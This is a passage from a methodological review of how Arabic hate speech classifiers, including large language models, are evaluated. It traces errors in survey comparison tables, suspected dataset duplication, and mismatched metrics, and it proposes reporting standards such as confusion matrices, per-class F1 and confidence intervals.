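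Fallatah (2025), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Hate Speech Detection in Arabic Dialects*, tested four language models on tweets from Saudi datasets. The test set had 800 offensive and 800 other tweets. The prompt asked whether a tweet was "offensive" or "not", again without a definition, and contained zero, one or three labelled examples:

| Model | F1, no examples | F1, one example | F1, three examples |
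|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA3 | 0.79 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Gemma2 | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| ALLaM, built for Arabic and English | 0.75 | 0.78 | 0.81 |

The tweets came from a collection of hate speech datasets, but Fallatah describes their labels as offensive or not offensive. If the original annotators marked only hate speech, their labels don't match the prompt, and a model that correctly called a personal insult offensive would lose points. This could explain why GPT-4o flagged 140 of the 800 tweets labelled not offensive but missed only 79 of those labelled offensive.

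Examples can partly replace a definition, because they show a model what annotators counted as offensive. But they can also make a model flag too many tweets. On a second test set, in which only 27% of the tweets were offensive, a single example lowered the macro F1 of all four models. GPT-4o's average recall rose from 0.85 to 0.87 while its accuracy fell from 0.87 to 0.84, so it must have caught more of the offensive tweets and wrongly flagged more of the others.

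With three examples in the prompt, GPT-4o missed 10% of offensive tweets in the first test set and 17% in the second. Fallatah attributes the difference to the model's tendency to favour the larger class. That explanation is doubtful, because the model classified one tweet at a time and had no information about how common each class was.

Differences between the two sets of tweets can't explain much of the change either. Only 850 offensive tweets were available, so at least 389 of the 439 in the second set must also have been in the first. The random choice of prompt examples is a more likely cause. If so, two researchers could use the same model, instructions and tweets and still get noticeably different scores.

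The four models mostly agreed with one another, with a kappa of 0.73. GPT-4o's kappa with the human labels was about the same, and the other three models' were lower, at around 0.65. The models may therefore label offensiveness by a similar standard that differs slightly from the annotators'. A majority vote of the four models had an F1 of 0.86, no better than GPT-4o alone.

Models may agree because they learned the same patterns from similar text, so their agreement isn't evidence that they are right. But they aren't always wrong when they disagree with the labels. Fallatah examined 60 errors and found the human label questionable in about 10% of them. Another 30% involved indirect hate or sarcasm, and a prompt about "offensive" tweets does little to direct a model to flag these.

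Neither Fallatah nor Tonneau and colleagues compared prompts with and without a definition, so we can't tell from their results how much a definition helps, but the effect could be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are hateful under a definition that includes sport, and 30 of those attack football clubs. A model that labels insults to clubs offensive but not hateful, and makes no other errors, would have an F1 of 0.82 for hate. If adding the definition to the prompt made it flag those 30 tweets too, its F1 would rise to 1, even though it would be no better at interpreting Arabic.

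Researchers could measure the effect of the definition by giving one model the same tweets with no definition, with OSACT4's definition and with the emoji collection's, while keeping the examples and all other instructions the same. The number of changed answers would show how sensitive the model was to the definition. Researchers could then score each set of answers against both datasets' rules to check whether the model had followed the definitions.

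A detailed definition might also have helped GPT-5 in the 2026 meme experiments by Kmainasi and colleagues, where it missed most of the memes that annotators labelled hateful.

Prompts can remove the need to merge classes, but they don't make different datasets measure the same thing. A model that follows one definition perfectly will still lose points on tweets labelled under another. The annotation guidelines for many Arabic datasets are unpublished, so researchers can't copy the rules into the prompt and have to reconstruct them from a short definition and a few examples.

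## Published comparison tables and their errors

Most readers find scores like these in a table compiled by someone else, in a survey or in a paper's review of earlier work. *Arabic hate speech detection using deep learning* (Itriq and Mohd Noor, 2025) covers 36 studies in two such tables. Each row describes a study's text cleaning, dataset, classes and limitations, with its result in a column headed "Best model/Performance". The results range from 47.6% to 99.73%. Some are accuracies and others are F1 scores, and the tables don't specify an averaging formula for any of them.

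Itriq and Mohd Noor conclude that transformers, the family of language models that includes BERT, score 93–99.14%, while older networks score about 72–92%. Tracing some of the entries back to the original papers helps show how reliable these ranges are.

Some errors are small. Itriq and Mohd Noor list six labels for ArHS instead of five, apparently because they split "religious discrimination" into "religious" and "discrimination". The 73% accuracy they list for it is correct, but a chance baseline calculated from their label count would be slightly wrong.

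### A three-class score listed with seven classes

One recurrent network appears in the survey's table with an accuracy of 95.38% on seven classes and in its text with 84.14%. Both figures come from Al Anezi (2022), in *Arabic Hate Speech Detection Using Deep Recurrent Neural Networks*, but 95.38% is the result for three classes. Neither figure measures how well the network handles new comments, because both are training accuracies, calculated on comments the network had already learned from. Al Anezi also reports accuracy on validation comments, which the network hadn't learned from:

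| Task | Classes | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 2 | 99.73% | 83.22% |
| Positive, negative or hateful | 3 | 95.38% | 86.40% |
| Five kinds of hate or abuse, normal positive, normal negative | 7 | 84.14% | 58.26% |

The seven-class entry in the survey's table is therefore 37 points higher than the validation accuracy of 58.26%. Even that accuracy may be slightly too high, because Al Anezi kept the version of the network that did best on the validation comments. The dataset also leaves out every comment on which the student annotators disagreed. Still, the result is far better than guessing, since the most common of the seven classes makes up only 21% of the comments.

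The two-class task apparently involved no hate speech, since Al Anezi describes it as separating positive from negative comments and adds hate speech only in the next experiment. If so, the highest figure in the survey's column, 99.73%, measures how well the network had memorised the tone of ordinary comments.

Al Anezi compares the network's training accuracy with the results of simpler classifiers, such as a decision tree that scored 34.8% on seven classes. The tree's score is almost certainly not training accuracy, because decision trees usually fit their training data nearly perfectly. If the comparison used the network's validation accuracy, its lead over the tree would be about 23 points instead of 49.

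### Two collections with the same class names

The survey lists an F1 of 98.6% for the small version of BERT in *ABMM* (Almaliki, Almars and colleagues, 2023) and 79% for a convolutional network by Alshalan and Al-Khalifa. Both teams collected about 9,300 tweets and used the classes normal, abusive and hateful, so a reader could easily attribute the 20-point gap to the systems.

The papers probably used different measures as well as different tweets. Almaliki and colleagues report 98.6% for accuracy, precision, recall and F1, which suggests that they weighted the averages by class size. The unweighted average of their F1 scores for each class, the macro F1, is 97%. For Alshalan and Al-Khalifa, the survey also lists an AUROC, a ranking measure that researchers usually calculate for two classes, so the 79% may come from a test of hate speech against everything else.

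Almaliki and colleagues seem to have swapped two labels in their table of class scores. It lists 281 hateful and 77 abusive test tweets, although the whole collection has 748 hateful tweets and 2,764 abusive ones. If they did, the F1 for hate speech is 94%, not the published 99%. They also tested their system on 936 tweets but a competing support vector machine on 1,871. Neither number matches the 30% they say they set aside for testing.

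There may be a more serious problem with the tweets themselves. The class sizes are almost exactly 1.6 times those of L-HSAB, the Levantine collection from 2019:

| Collection | Normal | Abusive | Hateful |
|---|---|---|---|
| L-HSAB | 3,650 | 1,728 | 468 |
| Almaliki and colleagues | 5,840 | 2,764 | 748 |
| Ratio | 1.60 | 1.60 | 1.60 |

A file that contained L-HSAB plus a second copy of 60% of each class would have exactly these class sizes. About two thirds of the test tweets would then have an identical copy outside the test set, and a classifier could label many of them by matching them to their copies. Duplication is only a suspicion, because Almaliki and colleagues write that they collected the tweets through hashtags, and the match could be a coincidence. But copied tweets would also explain why a very simple method, which gives each tweet the label of the most similar training tweets,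 reached 93% accuracy. Almaliki and colleagues promise public data in one part of the paper and data on request in another. Anyone who obtained the file could settle the question by searching it for duplicates.

### Accuracy beside macro F1

*Fine-grained hate speech detection in Arabic using transformer-based models* (Bensoltane and Zaki, 2024) reports a macro F1 of 61.68% on the OSACT5 tweets. Its model combines MARBERTv2 with a BiGRU, a network that reads text in both directions. Itriq and Mohd Noor describe the result as a score for detecting hate speech, but the task was to identify the type of hate, with seven classes.

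The same table lists 91.9% for iCompass, the winner of OSACT5, on the same task. That figure is its accuracy. Its macro F1, 52.8%, appears only in the survey's text. iCompass therefore seems to be 30 points ahead of a system that beat it by nine points on macro F1. The 84.5% listed for Alghamdi and colleagues is a third kind of score, micro F1, and their macro F1 was 77.5%. The table omits Althobaiti's 45.1% for type of hate, although it includes the two higher scores from the same paper.

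In a separate paper, Bensoltane reports a macro F1 of 93.16% for detecting offensive language, also with BERT and a BiGRU. If a survey called both tasks "hate speech detection", two similar systems would appear 31 points apart.

The next table sets out what limits the comparison of six of these entries. The last column contains only suspicions.

| Study | Class count | Commonest class | Measure in the survey's table | Documented limits | Suspected limits |
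|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duwairi and colleagues (ArHS) | 5, listed as 6 | not listed | accuracy | label list miscopied | data not public |
| Al Anezi | 3, listed as 7 | 57% | accuracy | training score; disputed comments removed | – |
| Almaliki and colleagues | 3 | 62% | accuracy and F1 | rival tested on a different number of tweets | weighted F1; copies in training and test sets |
| Alshalan and Al-Khalifa | 3 | not listed | F1 | data released as tweet IDs | two-class score |
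| iCompass | 7 | 89% | accuracy | macro F1 missing from the table | – |
| Bensoltane and Zaki | 7 | 89% | F1 | some insults missing from the training data | the same insults missing from the test data |

### Mistakes in copying

Several other entries in the survey's tables conflict with its text. For hate speech in the tweets of Zaghouani and colleagues, the text gives a precision of 57% and a recall of 66%, while the table gives an F1 of 66%. That precision and recall would produce an F1 of 61%, so the table probably lists the recall instead. Abu Farha and Magdy's OSACT4 system scores 73.7% for hate speech and 90.4% for offensive language in the text, but 76% and 87.7% in the table. The two pairs could be scores on the development and test sets, but the survey doesn't explain the difference.

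The dataset citations are also unreliable. Six rows credit the tweets to a paper published after the study that used them. For example, a 2020 entry to OffensEval is listed as using 12,698 tweets from Almaliki and colleagues, whose 2023 paper describes 9,352. The contest had 10,000 Arabic tweets. The reference numbers probably shifted while Itriq and Mohd Noor were editing, but the errors would mislead a reader checking whether two systems used the same data.

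Scores can differ widely even when the data come from the same source. Two rows use data from a 2022 challenge on posts about COVID-19, organised by the Algerian research centre CERIST. The system by Magnossão de Paula and colleagues has an F1 of 60% and an accuracy of 86%, while the one in Chiker (2023) has 99.14% for both. Only 11% of the posts were hateful, so a program that never flagged anything would have an accuracy of 89%, three points higher than the first system.

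Chiker added hateful examples by translating posts into another language and back. If Chiker did this before splitting the data, reworded versions of the same post could be in both the training and test sets. Such overlap can't fully explain the difference between the two studies' scores, because Chiker's system also reached 98% without the translated posts. The studies may have used different test sets, or Chiker may have reported a weighted F1.

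Original research papers contain similar errors in their summaries of earlier work. Bensoltane and Zaki list Althobaiti's macro F1 for type of hate as 25.25%, but Althobaiti's abstract reports 45.1%. The lower number may come from a different model or test. It places Althobaiti last instead of fourth among the five earlier systems in their table.

Al Anezi's literature summary has a column headed "Accuracy", but according to the paper's text, the 88.6% in that column is a precision score and the 84.7% is an F1 score. The reference numbers for those two rows also point to the wrong studies.

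### Claims to have beaten earlier work

Comparison tables do more harm when authors use them to show that a new system is better. Al Anezi calls the network's accuracy "higher than any similar method reported in the recent literature". That literature includes studies of English and Indonesian posts, a contest on detecting irony, and an accuracy of 98.7% on the 20,000 Arabic posts of Omar and colleagues. The best two-class validation accuracy in Al Anezi's paper is 90.30%, so the claim depends on using training accuracy. Even a higher validation score wouldn't have shown that the network was better, because Omar and colleagues used different posts and labelled every insult as hate.

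Almaliki and colleagues claim "an improvement over the state-of-the-art models" and support it with a table of four systems. One of the rivals is a version of AraBERT that Boulouard and colleagues (2022) tested on YouTube comments. Another is the network that Al-Hassan and Al-Dossari tested on their five classes of tweets. Each accuracy in the table comes from a different dataset:

| System | Accuracy | Texts | Classes |
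|---|---|---|---|
| ABMM | 98.6% | 9,352 tweets | 3 |
| AraBERT, from Boulouard and colleagues | 96% | 11,268 YouTube comments | 2 |
| Convolutional network with LSTM, from Al-Hassan and Al-Dossari | 75% | 11,000 tweets | 5 |
| Decision tree, from Al Anezi | 56.2% | social media comments | 3 |

The choice of systems for comparison also favours ABMM. The decision tree, which scored 56.2%, was one of the simple baselines that Al Anezi's network easily outperformed. A program that called every comment hateful would score slightly higher, at 57%, assuming the test had the same mix of classes as the full dataset. According to Itriq and Mohd Noor, the best model of Boulouard and colleagues reached 98%, which would have reduced ABMM's lead to less than one point. Almaliki and colleagues also list the 75% among the results of their own experiments, as though they had tested that network on their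 tweets.

*CNN-BiGRU-Focus* (Alhumoud, 2024) compares 14 earlier studies, including one on suicidal thoughts and two on general sentiment. It then describes a network's 99.89% accuracy on posts about Ashura, a Muslim day of remembrance, as a substantial improvement. The labels for those posts apparently came from a list of 623 hate-related terms that a program had expanded. A network trained on such labels can score close to 100% by learning the list, whether or not the posts are hateful, so this score can't be compared with results on tweets that people labelled.

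The details of Alhumoud's test are unclear as well. A diagram assigns 20% of the posts to training and 80% to testing, while the text assigns 80% to training. The word list marked 10% of posts as hateful, but the network classified 32% as hateful. If both figures describe the same posts, the network disagreed with the list on at least 22% of them, so its accuracy against the list's labels could not have been 99.89%.

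Bensoltane and Zaki made a much fairer comparison by including only systems scored on the same dataset. They chose the OSACT5 tweets because two newer collections weren't public. Their printed formula for macro F1 uses average precision and average recall, which would give 63.5% with their figures. Their published score is lower, at 61.68%, so they probably averaged the F1 scores of the classes instead, as the contest's organisers seem to have done.

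But their nine-point lead over iCompass is less certain than it looks. They describe 6,675 training tweets, exactly the number of normal and hateful tweets in their training set, so tweets that are offensive but not hateful must have been missing. If they also left the 617 such tweets out of the test set, their system was never tested on distinguishing an ordinary insult from hate speech, whereas iCompass was. They also count only one tweet about disability in the test set, and that tweet alone could change macro F1 by 14.3 points, more than the whole lead.

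### Religious hate at 52% and 97%

Two summaries of results for hate speech related to Islam can mislead when read together. Al Anezi reports that the best system of Aref and colleagues (2020) had an F1 of 52% on about 3,200 Arabic tweets about religious issues. Alhumoud cites an accuracy of 97.1% for a BERT model that detected Islamophobic tweets. A reader who compares the F1 with the accuracy might wrongly conclude that BERT had nearly solved a problem on which earlier networks did poorly.

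The topics are related, but the targets seem to differ. Al Anezi's table describes the first collection as comments about Sunnis and Shia, so probably much of the hate in it is between Muslim groups, whereas Islamophobia is hostility towards Muslims in general.

The measures differ too. Al Anezi's table also lists an accuracy of 79% for the first collection, which is much closer to 97.1%, but about 80% of those tweets were not hateful, so a program that never flagged any would have scored slightly higher. Alhumoud doesn't give the share of Islamophobic tweets in the other collection. If it were 3%, the same program would score 97% there. Without that share, we can't tell from the two results which system was better, or even which task was harder.

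### What the tables are good for

Survey tables make it easy to see which methods researchers have tried and on what data. Itriq and Mohd Noor list the classes for nearly every study, so a careful reader can spot many of the mismatches. They also note that private datasets make results hard to reproduce. Alhumoud gives a limitation for each earlier study. But the warning by Ermshaus and colleagues about comparing F1 across label distributions applies to any ranking based on such tables.

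The ranges that Itriq and Mohd Noor give for transformers and older networks are harder to defend. Thirteen of the 20 transformer rows with an F1 score have no score of 93% or higher. Two of the three transformers they list as "top techniques" also score below 93%, at 92.41% and 84.5%.

Transformers may well be better than the older networks, but the evidence for this comes from systems tested on the same tweets. In the survey's rows for the OSACT4 tweets, MARBERT has 84.8% for hate speech, against 76% for a network without a transformer. Althobaiti's results also support this. However, Alshalan and Al-Khalifa's convolutional network outperformed the BERT model they tested on their own dataset.

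## What a comparable evaluation would have to report

Researchers could prevent most of these errors by adding about a page to each paper. A reader who wants to compare two systems needs eight pieces of information about each:

| What to report | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|
| Label definitions and annotation guidelines | Classes with the same name cover different tweets, such as "hate" with and without insults to football clubs |
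| Number of test tweets in each class | F1 changes with the share of hateful tweets, even if the error rates don't |
| Full confusion matrix | Nobody can recalculate the score for a coarser label scheme |
| F1 for each class | A good average hides a class that the system never finds |
| Averaging formula and software settings | Readers take a weighted F1 for a macro F1, as with Husain's 95% |
| Chance baseline | A macro F1 of 45% on seven classes looks worse than guessing, which scores at most 14% |
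| Fixed public split without duplicates | Papers use different test tweets, or a system has already seen some of the answers |
| Several runs and a margin of error | A lead of one point looks like progress |

A one-sentence definition rarely settles borderline cases. In *Directions in abusive language training data, a systematic review*, Vidgen and Derczynski (2020) note that two datasets made for the same task can be "incommensurable" if their makers write different rules for it or apply the same rules differently. They advise publishing guidelines with examples that only just count as abuse. For Arabic tweets, such examples might include a curse on a political party or on a club's supporters.

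Reporting the formula isn't always enough either. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example in which one of three classes never occurs in the test set or the predictions. The same predictions have a macro F1 of 0.667 if the average leaves that class out and 0.444 if it counts the class as zero, and a software setting determines which. The same choice arises with the development set of the emoji collection, because its disability class is empty.

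Language models sometimes refuse to classify a hateful text, so researchers also have to choose how to score refusals. *Lessons from the trenches on evaluating machine-learning systems in materials science* (2025) recommends documenting how an evaluation treats them. Suppose 100 of 1,000 tweets are hateful, and a model refuses to classify 20 of those 100. It flags 70 of the other 80 and wrongly flags 30 normal tweets. Its F1 for hate is 0.70 if refusals count as misses, 0.78 if the researcher drops the refused tweets, and 0.82 if refusals count as "hateful" answers.

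A good split should also put all of an author's tweets in either the training set or the test set. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an analysis of a widely used English dataset in which one user wrote 99% of the racist tweets and two users wrote 70% of the sexist ones. With a random split, a classifier could do well on that dataset by learning to recognise three people's writing. Rahman and colleagues largely avoided this problem by starting from a random sample of Twitter. Only seven of the 9,534 users in their collection have more than two tweets in it.

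### Margins of error for rare classes

A paper also needs to report a confidence interval, because repeated training runs don't show how much a score depends on the choice of test tweets. By the reconstruction above, the winner of the OSACT5 hate speech task found about 169 of 272 hateful tweets, a recall of 62% with a 95% confidence interval of 56% to 68%.

When a class is very small, the method used to calculate a confidence interval matters. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) warns that two common methods, the Wald interval and the percentile bootstrap, can greatly understate uncertainty. The Wald interval uses a simple formula based on the normal curve, and the percentile bootstrap redraws the test set many times at random. If a system found both disability tweets in the emoji test set, either method would give an interval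 for recall from 100% to 100%, which shows no uncertainty even though the class has only two tweets. The Wilson interval, one of the alternatives the paper recommends, would run from 34% to 100%.

### Why the confusion matrix matters most

A confusion matrix provides four of the other items in the list, either directly or by calculation. Its rows add up to the class sizes, and its cells can be used to calculate F1 for each class, any average of those scores, and the score of a program that always gives the most common label. Readers can also use it to merge classes. Alam and colleagues published their matrix for the MAHED contest, and it would have been impossible to remove the hope class from their score without it.

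The reverse is impossible. In the merged example above, a classifier found 16 of 20 hateful tweets, wrongly flagged 4 of 80 normal ones and had a macro F1 of 0.875. Suppose the missed tweets and the false alarms are divided evenly between religious and nationality hate. The same two-class result would then be consistent with a three-class macro F1 of 0.85, if the classifier had put all 16 tweets in the right hate class, or 0.32, if it had put them all in the wrong one.

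Readers can sometimes reconstruct a two-class matrix from other figures, but rounding can leave more than one possible matrix. In an example from Baygin and colleagues, a paper reports accuracy, recall and specificity (the share of negative cases classified correctly) for a test set of 100 positive and 900 negative cases. Nine different matrices fit these figures at two decimals, but only one fits at four. A seven-class matrix has 49 cells, which a few averages cannot determine.

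A file with the system's answer for every test tweet is better still, and the checklist by Baygin and colleagues allows it in place of the matrix. With such a file, other researchers can rescore the system after correcting labels or removing duplicates. They can also compare two systems tweet by tweet with McNemar's test, which uses only the tweets that exactly one system classified correctly. If the systems are equally good, either one is equally likely to be the correct one on each of these tweets.

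Suppose system A correctly labels 12 more tweets than system B. If A alone was right on 20 tweets and B alone on 8, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time. If the counts were 110 and 98, the figure would be about 45%. The difference in accuracy is the same in both cases, and separate confusion matrices for the two systems would not show which case applies.

### When two F1 scores are comparable

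How far two published scores can be compared depends on what the evaluations share:

| What the two scores share | What a reader can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Test set, labels and formula | Compare them directly, allowing for the margin of error | iCompass and Meta AI at OSACT5 |
| Tweets, with one label scheme nested in the other | Merge the finer classes, then compare | Two-class and six-class systems on the tweets of Alsafari and colleagues |
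| Definitions, but not tweets | Compare cautiously, stating prevalence and sampling | Galileo's Arabic and Turkish scores at OffensEval |
| Neither definitions nor tweets | Don't rank the systems | Husain and Althobaiti |

Label schemes are nested if every finer class fits inside one coarser class, as in Alsafari and colleagues' collection. But without the six-class confusion matrices for that collection, readers can't tell whether the six-class systems were worse at the two-class task.

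Comparing F1 scores from different sets of tweets requires at least a correction for prevalence. For example, two systems could each have a precision, recall and F1 of 0.70 for hate. If the first was tested on data with 20% hateful tweets, it wrongly flagged 7.5% of the non-hateful ones. If the second was tested on data with 5% hateful tweets, it wrongly flagged only 1.6%. On the second dataset, the first system would have an F1 of 0.45 if its error rates stayed the same.

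The correction can't make the tweets equally hard, so sampling matters too. A shared test set would remove the problem, and Rahman and colleagues show one way to build it without keyword searches. They trained several classifiers on each of several older datasets and ran them all on a large random sample of tweets. They pooled the tweets that any classifier rated above a threshold, then drew from the pool at random for annotation. Search engine researchers have used a similar method for decades. About 14% of the annotated tweets were hateful, and the team estimated that the dataset covered more of the hate on Twitter than the best earlier one (14.6% against 10.4%). A test set built this way would still lack hate speech that every older classifier misses.

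Teams word their definitions of hate speech differently, so someone has to decide when two definitions are close enough for the third row. A small re-annotation study could settle this. Each team would label a few hundred of the other's tweets under its own guidelines, and new annotators would label the same tweets under the guidelines originally used for them. If both relabelings changed about the same number of labels, the definitions would be close enough in practice.

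### How far researchers follow existing advice

Most of this advice has been given before. Vidgen and Derczynski recommended in 2020 that every dataset come with a "data statement", a structured account of where the texts came from, who labelled them and how. For contests, Opitz recommends printing the metric's formula, justifying the choice of metric, reporting more than one number and considering naming several winners.

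The last suggestion comes from a 2017 SemEval contest on the sentiment of tweets, where 37 teams competed and two tied for first place on macro recall. The fifth-placed system had the highest accuracy and found 64–70% of the tweets in each class, while one of the winners found 88% in one class and 51% in another. A user who didn't know how common each class would be might reasonably prefer the fifth-placed system. In another SemEval contest, a team trained and tuned its system without knowing that the organisers used the other formula for macro F1.

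Of the 42 SemEval overviews that Opitz checked, 31 gave no reason for their metric or only a stock phrase such as "as is standard", and six gave a weak one. That leaves five with a sensible argument. (The paper prints their share as 10.9%, but five of 42 is 11.9%, which also brings the total to 100%.)

Newer benchmarks have similar gaps. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. About 78% of the benchmarks came with a definition of what they measured, but almost half of those definitions were of contested concepts, such as harmlessness. Bean and colleagues recommend that anyone who adapts an old benchmark explain the changes and report results on both versions. If the OSACT5 organisers had done this with the OSACT4 tweets, the two contests would be much easier to compare.

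| Practice | Works reviewed | Works that followed it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed annotation guidelines | 63 datasets of abusive language | 16 | Vidgen and Derczynski |
| Detailed information about annotators | the same 63 | 12 | Vidgen and Derczynski |
| Agreement figure with the measure named | 28 English hate speech datasets | 13 | Bäumler and colleagues |
| Formula for the metric | 42 contest overviews | 10 | Opitz |
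| Uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 445 language model benchmarks | about 71 | Bean and colleagues |

These counts depend partly on the reviewers' judgement. Two reviewers who coded the same 46 benchmark papers for Bean and colleagues agreed only moderately (average kappa 0.52). None of the reviews covers all eight items. Baygin and colleagues planned an audit of published papers but didn't carry it out, so it is unclear how many papers on Arabic hate speech would pass.

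Researchers also rarely reuse one another's datasets. Bäumler and colleagues found 24 papers that presented systems for multi-label hate speech detection. Those papers used 16 datasets in total, and only two of the datasets appeared in more than one paper.

### Multilingual HateCheck as a common test

One Arabic test set is already fixed, public and independent of any team's training data. It is part of *Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022), for which language experts wrote short messages in ten languages. The Arabic part has about 3,570 messages in Egyptian dialect, divided into 27 tests. Most tests contain one kind of hate speech, such as threats or dehumanisation. Others contain harmless messages that resemble hate, such as a reply that quotes a slur to condemn it. Four tests cover spelling habits specific to Arabic, including Arabizi, which is Arabic written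 in Latin letters and numerals.

Because each test has a single correct answer, its accuracy points to a particular weakness. Röttger and colleagues tried a language model trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese hate speech data:

| Arabic test | Correct answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Dehumanising a group | hateful | 92.9% |
| Hate written in Arabizi | hateful | 60.9% |
| Insulting an individual | not hateful | 56.2% |
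| Praising a protected group | not hateful | 47.6% |
| Insulting other groups, such as a profession | not hateful | 27.7% |
| Quoting hate speech to condemn it | not hateful | 10.3% |

The model flagged nine out of ten messages that condemned hate speech, which a reader given only a single score could have missed. Its F1 for hateful Arabic messages was 79.1%, but about 70% of the messages in the whole suite are hateful. If the Arabic share is similar, a program that flagged every message would have an F1 of 82% for hateful messages. The model's macro F1 was 59.4%, compared with about 41% for that program.

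The suite also shows how much an ordinary F1 score depends on its dataset. On the test sets that came with its training data, the model had a macro F1 of 84.7% for Spanish and 73.3% for Portuguese. On Multilingual HateCheck it scored 69.5% and 68.5%, which reduced the gap from 11 points to one. The messages aren't exact translations, but most of the original gap probably came from the tweets and labels.

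Later researchers have reused the suite, for instance in *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023). But a good result on it doesn't guarantee good performance on Twitter, as Perspective's low score on random Arabic tweets in the HateDay study showed. Hate is much rarer on Twitter than in the suite, whose messages are short, clear and free of context. Röttger and colleagues recommend using the suite to supplement real-world test sets.

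The Arabic portion of Multilingual HateCheck covers seven target groups and one dialect, so it can't show whether a system recognises abuse in Gulf or Levantine Arabic. Nearly 90% of the messages across the ten languages come from templates with a group's name filled in. A system that misreads one template may fail on all its copies, so a confidence interval that treats every message as independent would be too narrow. For 252 Arabic messages, at least two of three annotators disagreed with the label given by the expert who wrote the message. Röttger and colleagues kept these messages because they attributed most such disagreements to annotators not following the guidelines, but they marked them so that others can leave them out.

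### Objections to a common standard

A common label scheme could erase distinctions that matter locally, such as ArMI's class for prayers that God will harm women. No shared definition is neutral, either. Röttger and colleagues write that their list of protected groups broadly reflects "Western legal consensus". The list leaves out political ideology, the most common ground for hate in the tweets Zaghouani and colleagues studied.

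The reporting list doesn't require a common scheme. A team can keep its local classes and publish its confusion matrix so that others can merge the classes. Where definitions conflict, annotators can label the disputed cases separately. If they marked every attack on a club, party or social class as such, one researcher could count those tweets as hate and another could exclude them. This takes more annotation time, but Zaghouani and colleagues' annotators managed to answer 13 questions per tweet. Vidgen and Derczynski also want more standardisation, balanced against researchers' freedom to try new ideas.

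Platform rules are a more practical obstacle because they can prevent researchers from sharing a fixed test set. Vidgen and Derczynski cite an estimate that one dataset lost more than 60% of its content within a year as posts disappeared. They discuss artificial texts, donated posts and access arranged by the platforms as possible solutions. They call data trusts the most promising option. These institutions would store datasets and admit approved researchers, but they would need money and legal support.

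Most items on the list can be reported without sharing tweets. Class sizes, formulas and confusion matrices contain no tweet text, and a prediction file needs only an ID and a label for each tweet. Dataset owners can also keep the test set private and score other people's systems on it, as the emoji collection's owners did for Althobaiti, but this works only as long as someone maintains the service.

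Another objection is that F1 is the wrong measure for moderators because it ignores which kind of mistake does more harm in a given setting. Vidgen and Derczynski note that wrongly banning users may damage a community more than letting some abuse through, while missing racist abuse harms the people it targets.

This is a good reason to publish more than F1. The two classifiers from the arithmetic above, one of them more cautious, would make these mistakes on 1,000 tweets of which 50 are hateful:

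| | Missed hateful tweets | Wrongly flagged tweets | F1 for hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| First classifier | 10 | about 48 | 0.58 |
| Cautious classifier | 20 | about 10 | 0.67 |

The cautious classifier has the higher F1 and makes about half as many mistakes. But if missing a hateful tweet is more than about four times as bad as wrongly flagging a harmless one, the first classifier is the better choice. A moderator can work this out from the two confusion matrices and an estimate of how common hate is on the platform, but not from the F1 scores.
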